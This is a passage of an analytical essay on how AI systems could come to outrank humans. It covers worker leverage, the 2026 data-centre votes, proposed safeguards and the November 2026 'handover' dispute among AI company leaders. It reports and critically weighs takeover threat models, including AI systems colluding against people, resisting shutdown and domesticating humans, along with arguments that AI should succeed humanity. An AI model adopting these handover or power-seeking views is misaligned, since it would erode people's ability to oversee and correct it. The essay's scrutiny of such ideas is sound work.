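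A crude model shows how timing matters. Suppose the pressure workers can put on a government equals the share of them who have lost their jobs to AI, and so have the most reason to act, multiplied by the share of the economy's work that people still do, and so can refuse to do. When AI has replaced 10% of workers, the pressure is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. It peaks at 25% when AI has replaced half of them. After that, anger keeps growing, but the pressure falls because people have less work to withhold, and it is back to 9% when AI has replaced 90% of workers.

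In the model, Jedlička's social singularity is more promising than a revolt by people who have already lost their jobs, because employed people who acted on a forecast could do so while they still did 90% of the work. But few people will strike over something that may happen to them in ten years, especially if they find AI useful today. The model also leaves out votes. People keep their votes when they lose their jobs, but votes protect them only while officials and machines obey the election's winner.

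### When the weak combine

People have resisted powerful individuals since long before there were jobs or elections. *Hierarchy in the Forest* (Boehm, 1999), an anthropological study, describes how small bands of nomadic hunter-gatherers deal with a man who tries to give orders. They may laugh at or ignore him. If he persists, they may shun him, move away without him or, as a last resort, kill him. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the weaker members of the group combine to dominate the strongest.

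Boehm argues that such bands are equal even though people like to dominate others. Most people would rather have no master than risk serving one, so they form a coalition, which they have to maintain because new bullies keep appearing. He believes humans lived like this for thousands of generations, until about 12,000 years ago. He infers this from living foragers and from apes, and he notes that the equality often applied more to men than to women.

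The way foraging bands prevent domination depends on conditions that AI could change. No member of a band controls the food supply. Weapons let a group kill even its strongest member at little risk, and language lets people agree on a plan. Boehm thinks equality lasted as long as bands kept moving and people could leave a bully behind. Customers of an AI-run food industry would be more like farmers who depend on somebody else's grain store than foragers who can walk away.

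Some of the old sanctions would still work against an AI manager. Staff can ignore its orders, as the clerk at Andon Market sometimes does, and customers can shop elsewhere, but ridicule probably wouldn't work. Switching the system off, the equivalent of execution, means reaching every data centre that holds a copy. A human coalition might do better to act against the system's owners, who can go to prison or lose their reputations.

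Hendrycks borrows Boehm's idea to propose an AI "Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems that would work with people to restrain any system trying to seize power. He recognises that the coalition could not restrain a member stronger than all the others together, and that systems able to cooperate against a rogue AI could also cooperate against humans. He suspects they would, because AI systems have more in common with one another than with people, and people would have little to offer them in return.

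This suspicion goes further than the evidence. A shared design doesn't make two systems allies. AI judges often prefer AI-written prose, but the tests that changed the label on a text found no consistent preference for text labeled as AI-written. The proposal's deeper problem is that it wouldn't keep people at the top. Even if a Leviathan worked perfectly, the stronger AI systems protecting people from rogue AI could still interfere with people at will, which is what Pettit means by domination.

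### Lawyers without work

Peter Turchin, who studies the causes of revolutions, expects AI to provoke revolt from higher up the social scale. He contrasts people with horses. Between 1900 and 1960, engines helped reduce the number of horses in the United States from 21 million to 3 million, which caused little social disruption because horses have no social power. People have some, but the poor rarely overthrow a government by themselves. In Turchin's account, popular discontent becomes a revolution when "counter-elites" organise it. These are educated, ambitious people who expected a place near the top and didn't get one.

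Turchin worries most about law graduates. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro trained as lawyers, as did Lincoln and Gandhi. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 per thousand by 2010. Starting salaries for new lawyers have split into two groups, with about a quarter near $190,000 and about half near $60,000, and many in the lower group owe $160,000 or more for their degrees. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. In a country of 340 million people, that is the work of about 600,000 lawyers. However, people might buy more legal advice if it became cheaper.

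The young people whom employers had stopped recruiting into exposed occupations by 2026 fit Turchin's description fairly well. But he accepts that the number of Americans at the most rebellious age is now falling, and he expects people to learn to live with intelligent machines in the long run.

The rebels' aims are also unclear. Lawyers who had lost their careers might demand laws reserving legal work for humans, which would slow displacement. They might equally use AI to seize the top positions themselves, creating a human oligarchy. A revolutionary government with few experienced officials could rely on AI even more than the government it replaced.

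### The data-centre votes of November 2026

The clearest sign of organised resistance in 2026 came from American local elections. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 measures on data centres and sided against the industry in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. Some Ohio towns banned all data centres, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community required a public vote on any development costing over $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

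Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters opposed data centres, and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. So people could organise against the industry without waiting for politicians. Their leverage also does not depend on having a job, because AI needs land and electricity, and residents have some say over both.

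The votes are much weaker evidence about displacement. Voters worried about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control. A company could answer most of these complaints by building its own power station and paying part of its neighbours' bills, but that wouldn't satisfy someone who objected to AI systems outranking people. The voters also weren't acting on the kind of forecast of superhuman AI that Jedlička's theory requires, since most of their complaints concerned the buildings.

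The immediate effect on AI will probably be small. Some of the questions in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory, and a company that one town refuses can apply to another. A statewide ban would matter more, though developers could still build in other states or abroad. Ohio already has more than 200 data centres, and in a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones.

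### Four conditions that displacement needs

Displacement can go ahead only if four things happen:

1. AI systems become able to do the work of people at the top, at a price that institutions will pay.
2. Firms and governments hand decisions over to them.
3. Those that refuse lose out to rivals or change their minds.
4. People do not reverse the change while they still can.

Mass poverty is not on the list, because AI could outrank people even if they were all financially comfortable. AI–AI bias is not on the list either. Both would make the fourth condition more likely by leaving people with less money and fewer contacts to help them resist.

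If each of the four conditions had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 41%. At 95% each, it would be 81%. These numbers are only illustrations, and anyone can make a scenario look less likely by dividing it into more steps. The list is more useful for choosing where to intervene, because preventing any one of the conditions would be enough to prevent displacement.

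| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Who must act | Main cost | How competition could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ownership of AI companies | Loss of income | Legislatures and public funds | Lower returns for private investors | Companies move abroad |
| Decisions reserved for people | Delegation | Legislatures, regulators, employers | Slower and sometimes worse decisions | Faster rivals take the business |
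| Audits of AI judges | AI–AI bias | Employers, regulators, AI developers | Testing and human comparison | Employers skip audits that don't pay |
| Limits on AI-led AI development | Closure of the top rank | AI companies, chipmakers, governments | Slower progress, including in medicine | One company or country breaks the limit |

### Owning a share of the machines

Kulveit and colleagues propose a progressive tax on AI revenue to pay people an income and subsidise human work in important industries. A legislature can cut such payments in a single budget, so another approach is to make people part-owners of the AI companies.

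For example, a law could require large AI companies to give a public fund new shares each year equal to 2% of those already in existence. After *t* years, the fund would own

1 − 1/1.02^*t*

of each company, provided it never sold. That comes to 18% after ten years and half after 35. With a levy of 5% a year, the fund would own half after about 14 years. The other shareholders would pay for this, since their part of each company would shrink every year.

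Companies would have a reason to register in a country without the levy. A government could limit this by applying the levy to every company that sells AI in its market, but companies might leave a small country's market rather than pay. The fund would also take time to grow, and if wages fell first, people would need the income years before it arrived.

The form of ownership also matters. If the state controlled the fund, it would gain the leverage over citizens that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. If every citizen held shares personally, the poorest would probably sell theirs first, and ownership would become concentrated again. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would also stop people from using their shares to pay for an emergency.

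Shared ownership does nothing by itself about who makes the decisions. If the twelve owners of all AI became 300 million owners who never overruled their AI managers, the income would be much fairer and control would still pass to the machines. (Laws that deny AI legal personhood have the same gap.)

### Keeping some decisions for people

The bank officer signed every loan and still lost the ability to judge them, so a law that required only a human signature would not have helped her. She would have needed regular practice at deciding without AI.

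Such practice can be inexpensive. Suppose her bank receives 100,000 applications a year and its officers decide one in twenty without an AI recommendation. If each decision takes 40 minutes and costs $40 of an officer's time, the practice costs $200,000 a year, or $2 per application. In a recession like the one in the earlier example, checks by practised officers would gain the bank $15 per application after costs, or $1.5 million that year. Checks by officers who had lost the skill would not cover their own cost. The practice would pay for itself if such a recession year came at least once every seven and a half years.

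A bank that kept its people in practice would therefore not necessarily lose out to competitors. It could if its shareholders looked only at the next quarter, but regulators could help by requiring the same practice of every bank. That solution would be much harder to apply to air defence, where a country that waited for a human decision might lose the battle. Reserving decisions for people can also do harm that isn't financial. If AI became clearly better than people at diagnosing cancer, some patients would die because of a rule that gave a doctor the final say.

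Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to measure whether such rules work. Governments could track how much money AI systems spend without human approval and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. They could also require AI systems to produce work that people can understand. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct democracy would be enough, because AI could have shaped the culture in which people form their opinions.

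AI companies have written their own rules about human control. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). The draft puts human control before capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

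These rules address disobedience, so they would help most against an AI takeover. The finance minister could still become a figurehead, but she would be able to dismiss her AI advisers if she decided to. Microsoft would be at a disadvantage whenever its model gave up on a task that a less careful competitor's model finished.

OpenAI's revised Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, comes a little closer to the problem of delegation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI organised its guidance around five values, including human agency. But the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what a person wants. Faithfulness and agency could conflict when a user asks a model to take over all her financial decisions. A model that always complied would be faithful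 to her request, but could leave her unable to manage her finances without it.

Companies can also change the rules they write. Even their leaders argued publicly in November 2026 over whether people should ever cede power to superintelligent AI. A law would be harder to change, but legislators would have to decide which requests for help a company must refuse, and many customers would resent being refused.

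### Checking the judges

An audit for AI–AI bias would cost less than either of these safeguards. An auditor could show a model 2,400 pairs of job applications, with each pair describing the same career in one version written by a person and another by AI. A model with no preference would choose the AI version between 48% and 52% of the time in about 95 out of 100 audits. A model with a preference strong enough to leave only 27% human-written applications after five rounds of selection would choose the AI version about 55% of the time, which the audit would easily detect.

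To find out whether the AI versions were better, the auditor would also need to pay people, ideally those who hire for such jobs, to judge many of the same pairs. This would probably cost far more than running the model. A panel as small as Laurito and colleagues' could not show whether a small gap was real.

If competing employers all screen applicants with similar models, the models' bias puts none of them at a disadvantage, and each can save money by not auditing. So regulators would probably have to require audits, or AI developers would have to do them before releasing a model. Even a perfect audit would protect only applicants whom the screening model had treated unfairly, not those who lost because an AI system really could do the job better.

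### Limiting how AI builds AI

A company that wants to remain able to reject one AI system and build a different one could let AI help with research but have its staff decide what to train. The staff would also test each new model with tools that the previous model did not build.

Strict limits on AI use would slow a company that adopted them alone. If METR's estimates for Anthropic held elsewhere, a company that gave up all help from AI would make only 60% as much progress as a similar rival, and would fall almost five months further behind each year. Letting AI do most of the work under human direction would slow a company much less, but a company under pressure could gradually reduce that direction to formal approval.

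In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes stopping the race earlier, by having governments prevent companies from building AI that is at once highly autonomous, highly general and more capable than people. Companies could still build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of these properties or stays under guaranteed human control. For example, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins can outperform people at that task without being able to run a ministry. If the limit held, it would remove the first condition for displacement, because no AI system could do the work of the people at the top.

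His plan relies on computing power, which is easier to measure than intelligence. Governments would cap the total computation that goes into a model at 10²⁷ operations, more than any model trained by March 2025 had used, and would also cap its running speed. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for harm even without proof of fault, and their executives could in some cases face criminal charges. The most capable systems would need a licence. Enforcement would start with a handful of companies, since one firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. The chips could be designed to check their location and run only with permission.

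Aguirre acknowledges that cures for some diseases would take longer and that governments would gain a good deal of power over computing. The cap would also become less effective over time. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most advanced AI, after five years developers could get the results of 10²⁹ operations from 10²⁷, and governments would have to lower the cap about a hundredfold to keep capability where it was. If AI doubled the pace of research into efficiency, they would have to do so within two and a half years.

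Tool AI could still do much office work, so people might lose their wages to it even if it never ranked above them socially. The owners of these systems could form a human oligarchy, and Aguirre accepts that concentrated power would remain a concern.

The plan also needs the United States and China to agree. Aguirre thinks they could, because neither country could control a superintelligent AI, so the winner of the race would lose its power along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat. The argument is persuasive about the end of the race, but displacement could also happen through smaller steps, and the country that takes them first benefits from many of them. A slightly better AI general helps the country that appoints it, even if a long series of such appointments eventually leaves no human in command.

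## Whether it would be a catastrophe

Every safeguard against displacement has drawbacks. Whether people should accept them depends on how bad it would be for humans to rank below AI, and some writers think it might not be bad at all.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. He later defined it as a risk that could bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to an early end, or could permanently ruin most of its chances of developing well. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Neither definition requires anyone to die. Ord's examples include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a dystopia that nobody can escape.

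Because both definitions concern potential, people could live comfortably during an existential catastrophe. In Bales's scenario of an AI civilisation beyond Earth, people would have one planet in a galaxy of at least 100 billion stars. If the value of the future depends on how many worlds people could have filled with good lives, humans would have lost nearly all of that value, however pleasant life on Earth remained. Two centuries of misery would not be an existential catastrophe under either definition if humanity then fully recovered.

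Comfortable subordination is therefore not an existential catastrophe if people can still end it. If they can't, the answer depends largely on whether the lives of AI systems have value. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" could cover AI, and Ord writes that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create. On either definition, a galaxy full of flourishing AI systems might be a success even if humans ranked at the bottom. But if feeling gives a life its value and those systems felt nothing, the same galaxy would be almost worthless.

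Kulveit and colleagues call the permanent disempowerment of humanity an existential catastrophe without first settling what AI systems feel. That makes sense if humanity's potential includes deciding its own future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, defends a similar view. Even in the optimistic scenarios popular in San Francisco, people become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct, and Teslo cannot see when most of humanity would have agreed to this. Someone who thinks only wellbeing matters will want to know what harm the arrangement does.

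### The aristocrats who lost their rank

In a January 2025 online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett argued that peaceful disempowerment could be a good thing. His main example was the aristocracy, which lost influence during the industrial revolution. Few people now regret this. Because the economy grew, others could become richer without individual aristocrats becoming poorer, and people outside the aristocracy mostly gained. Barnett thinks humans could likewise lose rank and still profit from trade with AI systems that had different goals. He also thinks AI systems might matter morally, since he considers sentience a far better moral boundary than the difference between biology and silicon. He notes that parents already accept that their children will grow up and pursue their own aims.

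Ian Turner, another participant, asked what humans would have to sell once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett replied that they could live on land, businesses and investments, as retired people do. Turner answered that AI systems would probably be better investors and end up owning all the capital. The earlier arithmetic on saving supports Turner's view that ownership would shift toward AI. The careful heirs, whose lead lasted nine centuries in that calculation, would keep it for only about 184 years if AI earned returns two percentage points higher than theirs. Barnett could accept this, because those heirs would be getting richer the whole time.

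The comparison with aristocrats has other weaknesses. As British aristocrats lost their privileges, they moved towards legal equality with everyone else. The change was slow, and most hereditary peers kept their seats in the House of Lords until 1999. Aristocrats could also join the people who were replacing them. In 1895 the Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, whose family had made its fortune in railways. In 1963 the Earl of Home gave up his title to serve as prime minister from the House of Commons. Humans could not join an elite of AI systems by marrying into it or giving up a title.

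The new industrial elite was also human and needed the same air and food as the old one, so the two shared many interests. Even so, the old elite did not always fare well. Many Russian nobles lost their estates after 1917, and some lost their lives. Barnett's example shows that a ruling group can lose its rank peacefully when the winners respect the law, but Turner doubted that AI systems would respect it.

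The argument depends more on the claim that AI systems matter morally than on the history. Suppose displacement deprived each of 8 billion people of a tenth of what makes life worth living, a loss equivalent to 800 million lives, but allowed a trillion AI systems to flourish. If there were only one chance in a thousand that these systems mattered as much as people, the expected gain would be equivalent to a billion lives, and displacement would be worth it.

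This calculation could justify killing every human. If the chance were one in a hundred, the expected gain would be 10 billion lives, which would outweigh the loss. Barnett rules that out by requiring a peaceful and lawful transition, but a utilitarian who relied only on the calculation would have no reason to require one. The calculation also assumes that AI systems could flourish only by outranking people. Barnett's comparison with children suggests otherwise, because grown children become their parents' equals and don't usually need to govern them to live well.

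A comment in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, notes that Barnett has changed his mind. In 2023 he thought displacement would be very bad and that people might use AI for forecasting and coordination to prevent it. By 2025 he and his co-authors regarded it as inevitable and good. The change doesn't make his later view wrong, but the earlier argument that people could prevent displacement still needs an answer.

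### A kind ruler

Pettit would object to displacement even if AI systems treated everyone well. He illustrates domination with Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Torvald adores his wife and lets her do nearly anything she likes. But the law and customs of the time allow him to stop her whenever he chooses, so Pettit considers her unfree even when Torvald permits everything. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference because none of them can interfere with the others at will.

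The woman in the state-funded flat would fail this test no matter how kind the AI systems above her were, and she might work hard to stay in their favour.

Almost everyone already depends on a government that could ruin them, but Pettit argues that a state doesn't dominate its citizens if they share control over it on equal terms. A modern welfare office has great power over a claimant, but she can appeal to a court and vote against the minister. If AI systems displaced humans at the top of the hierarchy, people would lose that control.

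The case is harder if the AI ruler's designers had made it unable to harm her. It could not stop her payment at will, so perhaps it would not dominate her. But if it could rewrite its own rules, or choose a successor with different ones, the restraint would last only until it used that power. Her protection would have to come from outside the AI system, such as from people who could check its rules and enforce them.

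In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people's resentment in such cases is really about being someone's inferior. Roughly, one person is another's inferior if the other has more power or authority over her, or receives more regard than she does, and nothing makes up for the difference. Several things can make up for a manager's authority over an employee. She takes his orders only at work and only about work, she can resign, and her vote counts as much as his. A human under AI rule could not opt out of it, and her vote might have no effect.

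Kolodny's complaint is about inferiority to another person. A river that floods someone's house every spring does not make her its inferior. If AI systems are not persons either, then losing a payment because of one is a misfortune, or the fault of the humans who set it up. If they are persons, the complaint applies in full. This is a problem for Barnett, because the moral status that would make AI's rise valuable would also make humans AI's inferiors.

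Unlike a river, even a system that felt nothing could hear the woman's case, give its reasons and decide against her, and she would have to plead with it as if it were a person. Other people might treat its opinion of her as settling her worth. Kolodny's account doesn't obviously cover this, but many people would find it humiliating.

### What the treatment of animals suggests

Even people who don't care about status have reason to worry about a ruler nobody can hold to account. Humans kill roughly 80 billion land animals for food every year, many after short lives in crowded sheds. A Vox essay excerpted in beSpacific's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?* argues that people excuse such cruelty by citing their superior intellect. It quotes the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, who finds it comical that people denied animals consciousness for centuries because animals supposedly lacked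 reason, but now that machines can reason, take comfort in having feelings, which animals share. An AI system could use the same excuse to justify mistreating humans.

Some animals do well under human control. Dogs sleep on sofas and have health insurance, while pigs, which do about as well on many intelligence tests, mostly go to slaughter. The difference comes from human tastes, and neither animal has any say in it. Elon Musk has repeatedly predicted that people will be "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent AI. Labradors generally have good lives, but this depends on humans continuing to like them.

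Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* replies to this argument and to the gorilla problem. Humans dominate other species because natural selection rewarded ancestors who beat their rivals. AI did not evolve that way. It more closely resembles a domesticated animal, meaning one whose reproduction humans control. Dog breeders selected against aggression for thousands of years, and companies now select against chatbots that insult or endanger their customers. Dogs still occasionally show wolves' instincts, but AI has no wild ancestor, so developers could aim for a machine with no instinct for self-preservation.

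The reply weakens the claim that an intelligent machine would want to dominate people for its own sake. It is a weaker answer to the example of chickens, because farmers keep hens in cages to produce cheap eggs, not out of an evolved rivalry with them. An AI system could mistreat people just as impersonally if they occupied land or used electricity that it needed for something else. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking doesn't depend on evolution either, since a machine with almost any lasting goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

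Under the comparison with domestication, safety also depends on humans controlling how AI reproduces. The essay's example is that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code and speeding up the development of its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). People still decided which models to train and release. If they stopped, AI would have gone feral by the essay's definition.

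AI might domesticate humans. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* considers this likelier than extinction, because an AI system clever enough to want to survive would know that it needed people to pay its bills and repair its cables. It would do better to reward loyal humans than to fight them. The essay expects most people to enjoy the result, with robotaxis, private tutors and less crime. But a small and growing minority, including felons and dissidents, would be blacklisted from banks and planes. High average comfort could therefore hide serious harm to people the system had judged badly. The prediction also depends on AI needing humans for maintenance. If robots could do that work, humans would lose this protection and could go extinct through neglect.

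### AI as humanity's rightful heir

Some people think AI ought to take humanity's place. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, calls the succession inevitable. He argues that nobody can stop it because no single authority speaks for humanity. In his view, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent agents will acquire the most resources and power over time. He suggests that people could think of these machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

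Carlsmith's point that clever chimpanzees never controlled mice counts against the last step, and governments have halted research before, as most did with human cloning. Even if all the steps were right and succession were inevitable, that would not make it good. People treat the diseases of ageing even though ageing is inevitable.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella would approve of AI displacing humans only if it were a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place. He wants people to aim for such a successor, and one of his requirements is that it be conscious. His view is more demanding than Sutton's, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, and people would have to judge whether an AI was conscious before they gave up the power to correct a mistake.

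Other versions of this view have weaker requirements. Teslo quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis which holds that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that humans are a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main program. Musk became interested in AI partly to oppose similar ideas held by Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. According to Teslo, Musk now seems to have made peace with these ideas and has described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader". Teslo thinks few people hold this view, even in San Francisco.

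Stewart (2024) argues in *The human biological advantage over AI* that only creatures with a central nervous system can understand what their actions do to others, because they feel pain and love in their own bodies. In Stewart's view, an AI system could imitate empathy, as a psychopath does, but might drop it as soon as its calculations changed. Stewart uses this argument against the "lure of surrender", the tempting thought that if humans have made a mess of the world, it would be a relief to let something better run it.

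The argument relies on the claim that no machine could have such feelings, which Stewart mostly asserts rather than proves. Stewart also gives too much weight to having a nervous system, since mice have one too, and the people who ran the worst regimes in history could all feel pain.

A better reply is that even if AI were wiser than people, this would not give it the right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that expertise confers authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but that gives her no authority over his diet. In "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams imagined benevolent and far-sighted aliens who concluded that the world would be better without humans. He thought that at some point the only question left would be which side one was on. Barnett would call this mere partiality towards one's own kind. Williams might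 agree, but add that people do nothing wrong by caring especially about one another.

The belief that humans exist to create their machine successors could help justify a hierarchy with AI at the top, even if the belief is false. Competence is a riskier justification because an AI general could lose a war, whereas no such failure could disprove the succession belief. Most humans would probably reject it, as people at the bottom of the caste societies Berreman described rejected the beliefs that justified their low rank. It would matter more among engineers and officials, who might otherwise refuse to build the AI systems or obey them.

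The belief that AI will inevitably displace humans may be more influential than belief in AI's worth. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) covers an October lecture by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball said that many people in the industry expect AI to take over companies and governments, and that they accept this only because they think nothing can stop it. He rejects "the forfeiture of human primacy". He argued against inevitability on the grounds that anyone who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. He admitted that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete human ones, many principles of liberalism might not survive. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026),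 with a note that the views were his own.

### The handover dispute of November 2026

Within days the argument had reached the heads of the largest AI companies. On 22 November, after a breakthrough at Anthropic on a famous mathematics problem, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. In the same statement, quoted in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), Wang said he wanted technology that gave everyone more agency, but found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

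Three days later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once self-driving cars demonstrably save more lives than human drivers, insisting on a human driver looks irrational, and perhaps unethical, and that the same would apply to medicine and disaster prevention.

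Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research projects and "ordering humans" around, and described a possible economy in which AI systems allocated resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people, perhaps using values derived from humans. But he had said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

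Amodei rejected the charge the same day, a week after Anthropic had gone public, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared such a surrender to autocracy, saying that a dictator might decide faster than a parliament but that speed would not justify giving up self-determination. Pettit could fully agree with this argument. Amodei pointed to earlier essays in which he had defended democratic oversight, but The Straits Times noted that he did not address the remarks Axios had quoted. Axios stood by its report.

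OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had taken a similar position earlier in the month, calling a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei accused rivals who talked this way of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". All three men run companies or laboratories that compete to automate more work, and each has a commercial reason to sound reassuring.

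Amodei's main defence was a distinction between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it carry out a task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug. This distinction is clear for a drug but much less clear for the finance minister, whose AI advisers draft each budget from beginning to end and leave her to sign it. Drafting a budget, hearing a benefits appeal and choosing a general are all tasks. A society could assign so many of them to AI that AI governed it, without ever voting to hand over power.

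Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. A company slide that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box" was some evidence against it, but Mowshowitz traced the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubted that it had full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing, and from more explicit statements by other leaders at the company, that he supports a handover. Williams also cited Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours a handover, which is a personal impression not based on a survey.

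Mowshowitz's larger complaint was that none of the companies has a workable plan for staying in control of superintelligent AI, even though their leaders know that the public would hate a handover. The only alternative to a handover he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI. One researcher at a large AI laboratory told Teslo that he didn't prefer permanent disempowerment, but that he could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and that it was still better than everyone dying. If the researcher is right about the options, humans can stay in control only by not building such systems.

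### Whether AI could be the lower caste

Keeping humans on top also raises a moral problem. If some AI systems turned out to be conscious, a law that made them property forever because they were machines would create a caste-like order.

Developers might try to avoid the problem by building AI systems that enjoy serving. The Human Progress essay takes as its model the talking cow in Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which recommends the best cuts of its own body to diners. The essay holds that AI should accept being switched off just as willingly. This is a sensible safety requirement for a machine that feels nothing, but Adams's scene suggests an objection if the machine is conscious. His hero is horrified by the cow, and its enthusiasm makes matters worse. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have argued that people should not create a being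 with human-like moral status and design it to undervalue itself. Pettit's account supports the same conclusion, since Nora would be no freer if someone had raised her to love being ruled.

Human control could still be justified for a time. Nobody can yet reliably tell whether an AI system has safe goals, and people restrict one another's freedom on weaker grounds, for example by quarantining travellers who may be infected. But quarantine ends when the traveller proves healthy. If no evidence could ever end human control over conscious AI, that control would look more like a caste system than a quarantine.

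Equal standing for humans and AI systems is the obvious remedy, but giving each person and each AI system one vote would lead to humans being displaced. If 80 billion copies of conscious AI systems could vote alongside 8 billion people, humans would hold about 9% of the votes, and a company could create a few billion more voters by renting computers. A constitution could instead give humans and AI systems separate chambers, each with a veto over laws that affected the group it represented, so that neither group legally outranked the other.

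David Hume's account of justice gives a reason to doubt that humans could keep a veto over much more powerful AI systems. In 1751 he imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that the rules of justice would not apply to them and they could have no property. On his view, a human veto would last only as long as AI systems chose to honour it. It might also give humans little power, as the British monarch's unused veto over legislation suggests.

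Barnett's reply to Turner is the best answer to Hume. Every individual is already helpless against the rest of society, yet the law protects people who could never defend themselves, including infants and people with severe disabilities. But that protection works because other humans enforce it, and they have all been infants and may one day be disabled. AI systems would not share this reason, since they have never been human and never will be. They might still have a selfish reason to protect weaker minds, since each generation of AI could expect a stronger one to replace it. A rule letting the strong do as they like with the weak would benefit a model only until a stronger one arrived, perhaps within a year. But the model could as easily support a rule that protected only outdated machines, and humans would need some way to be included in it.
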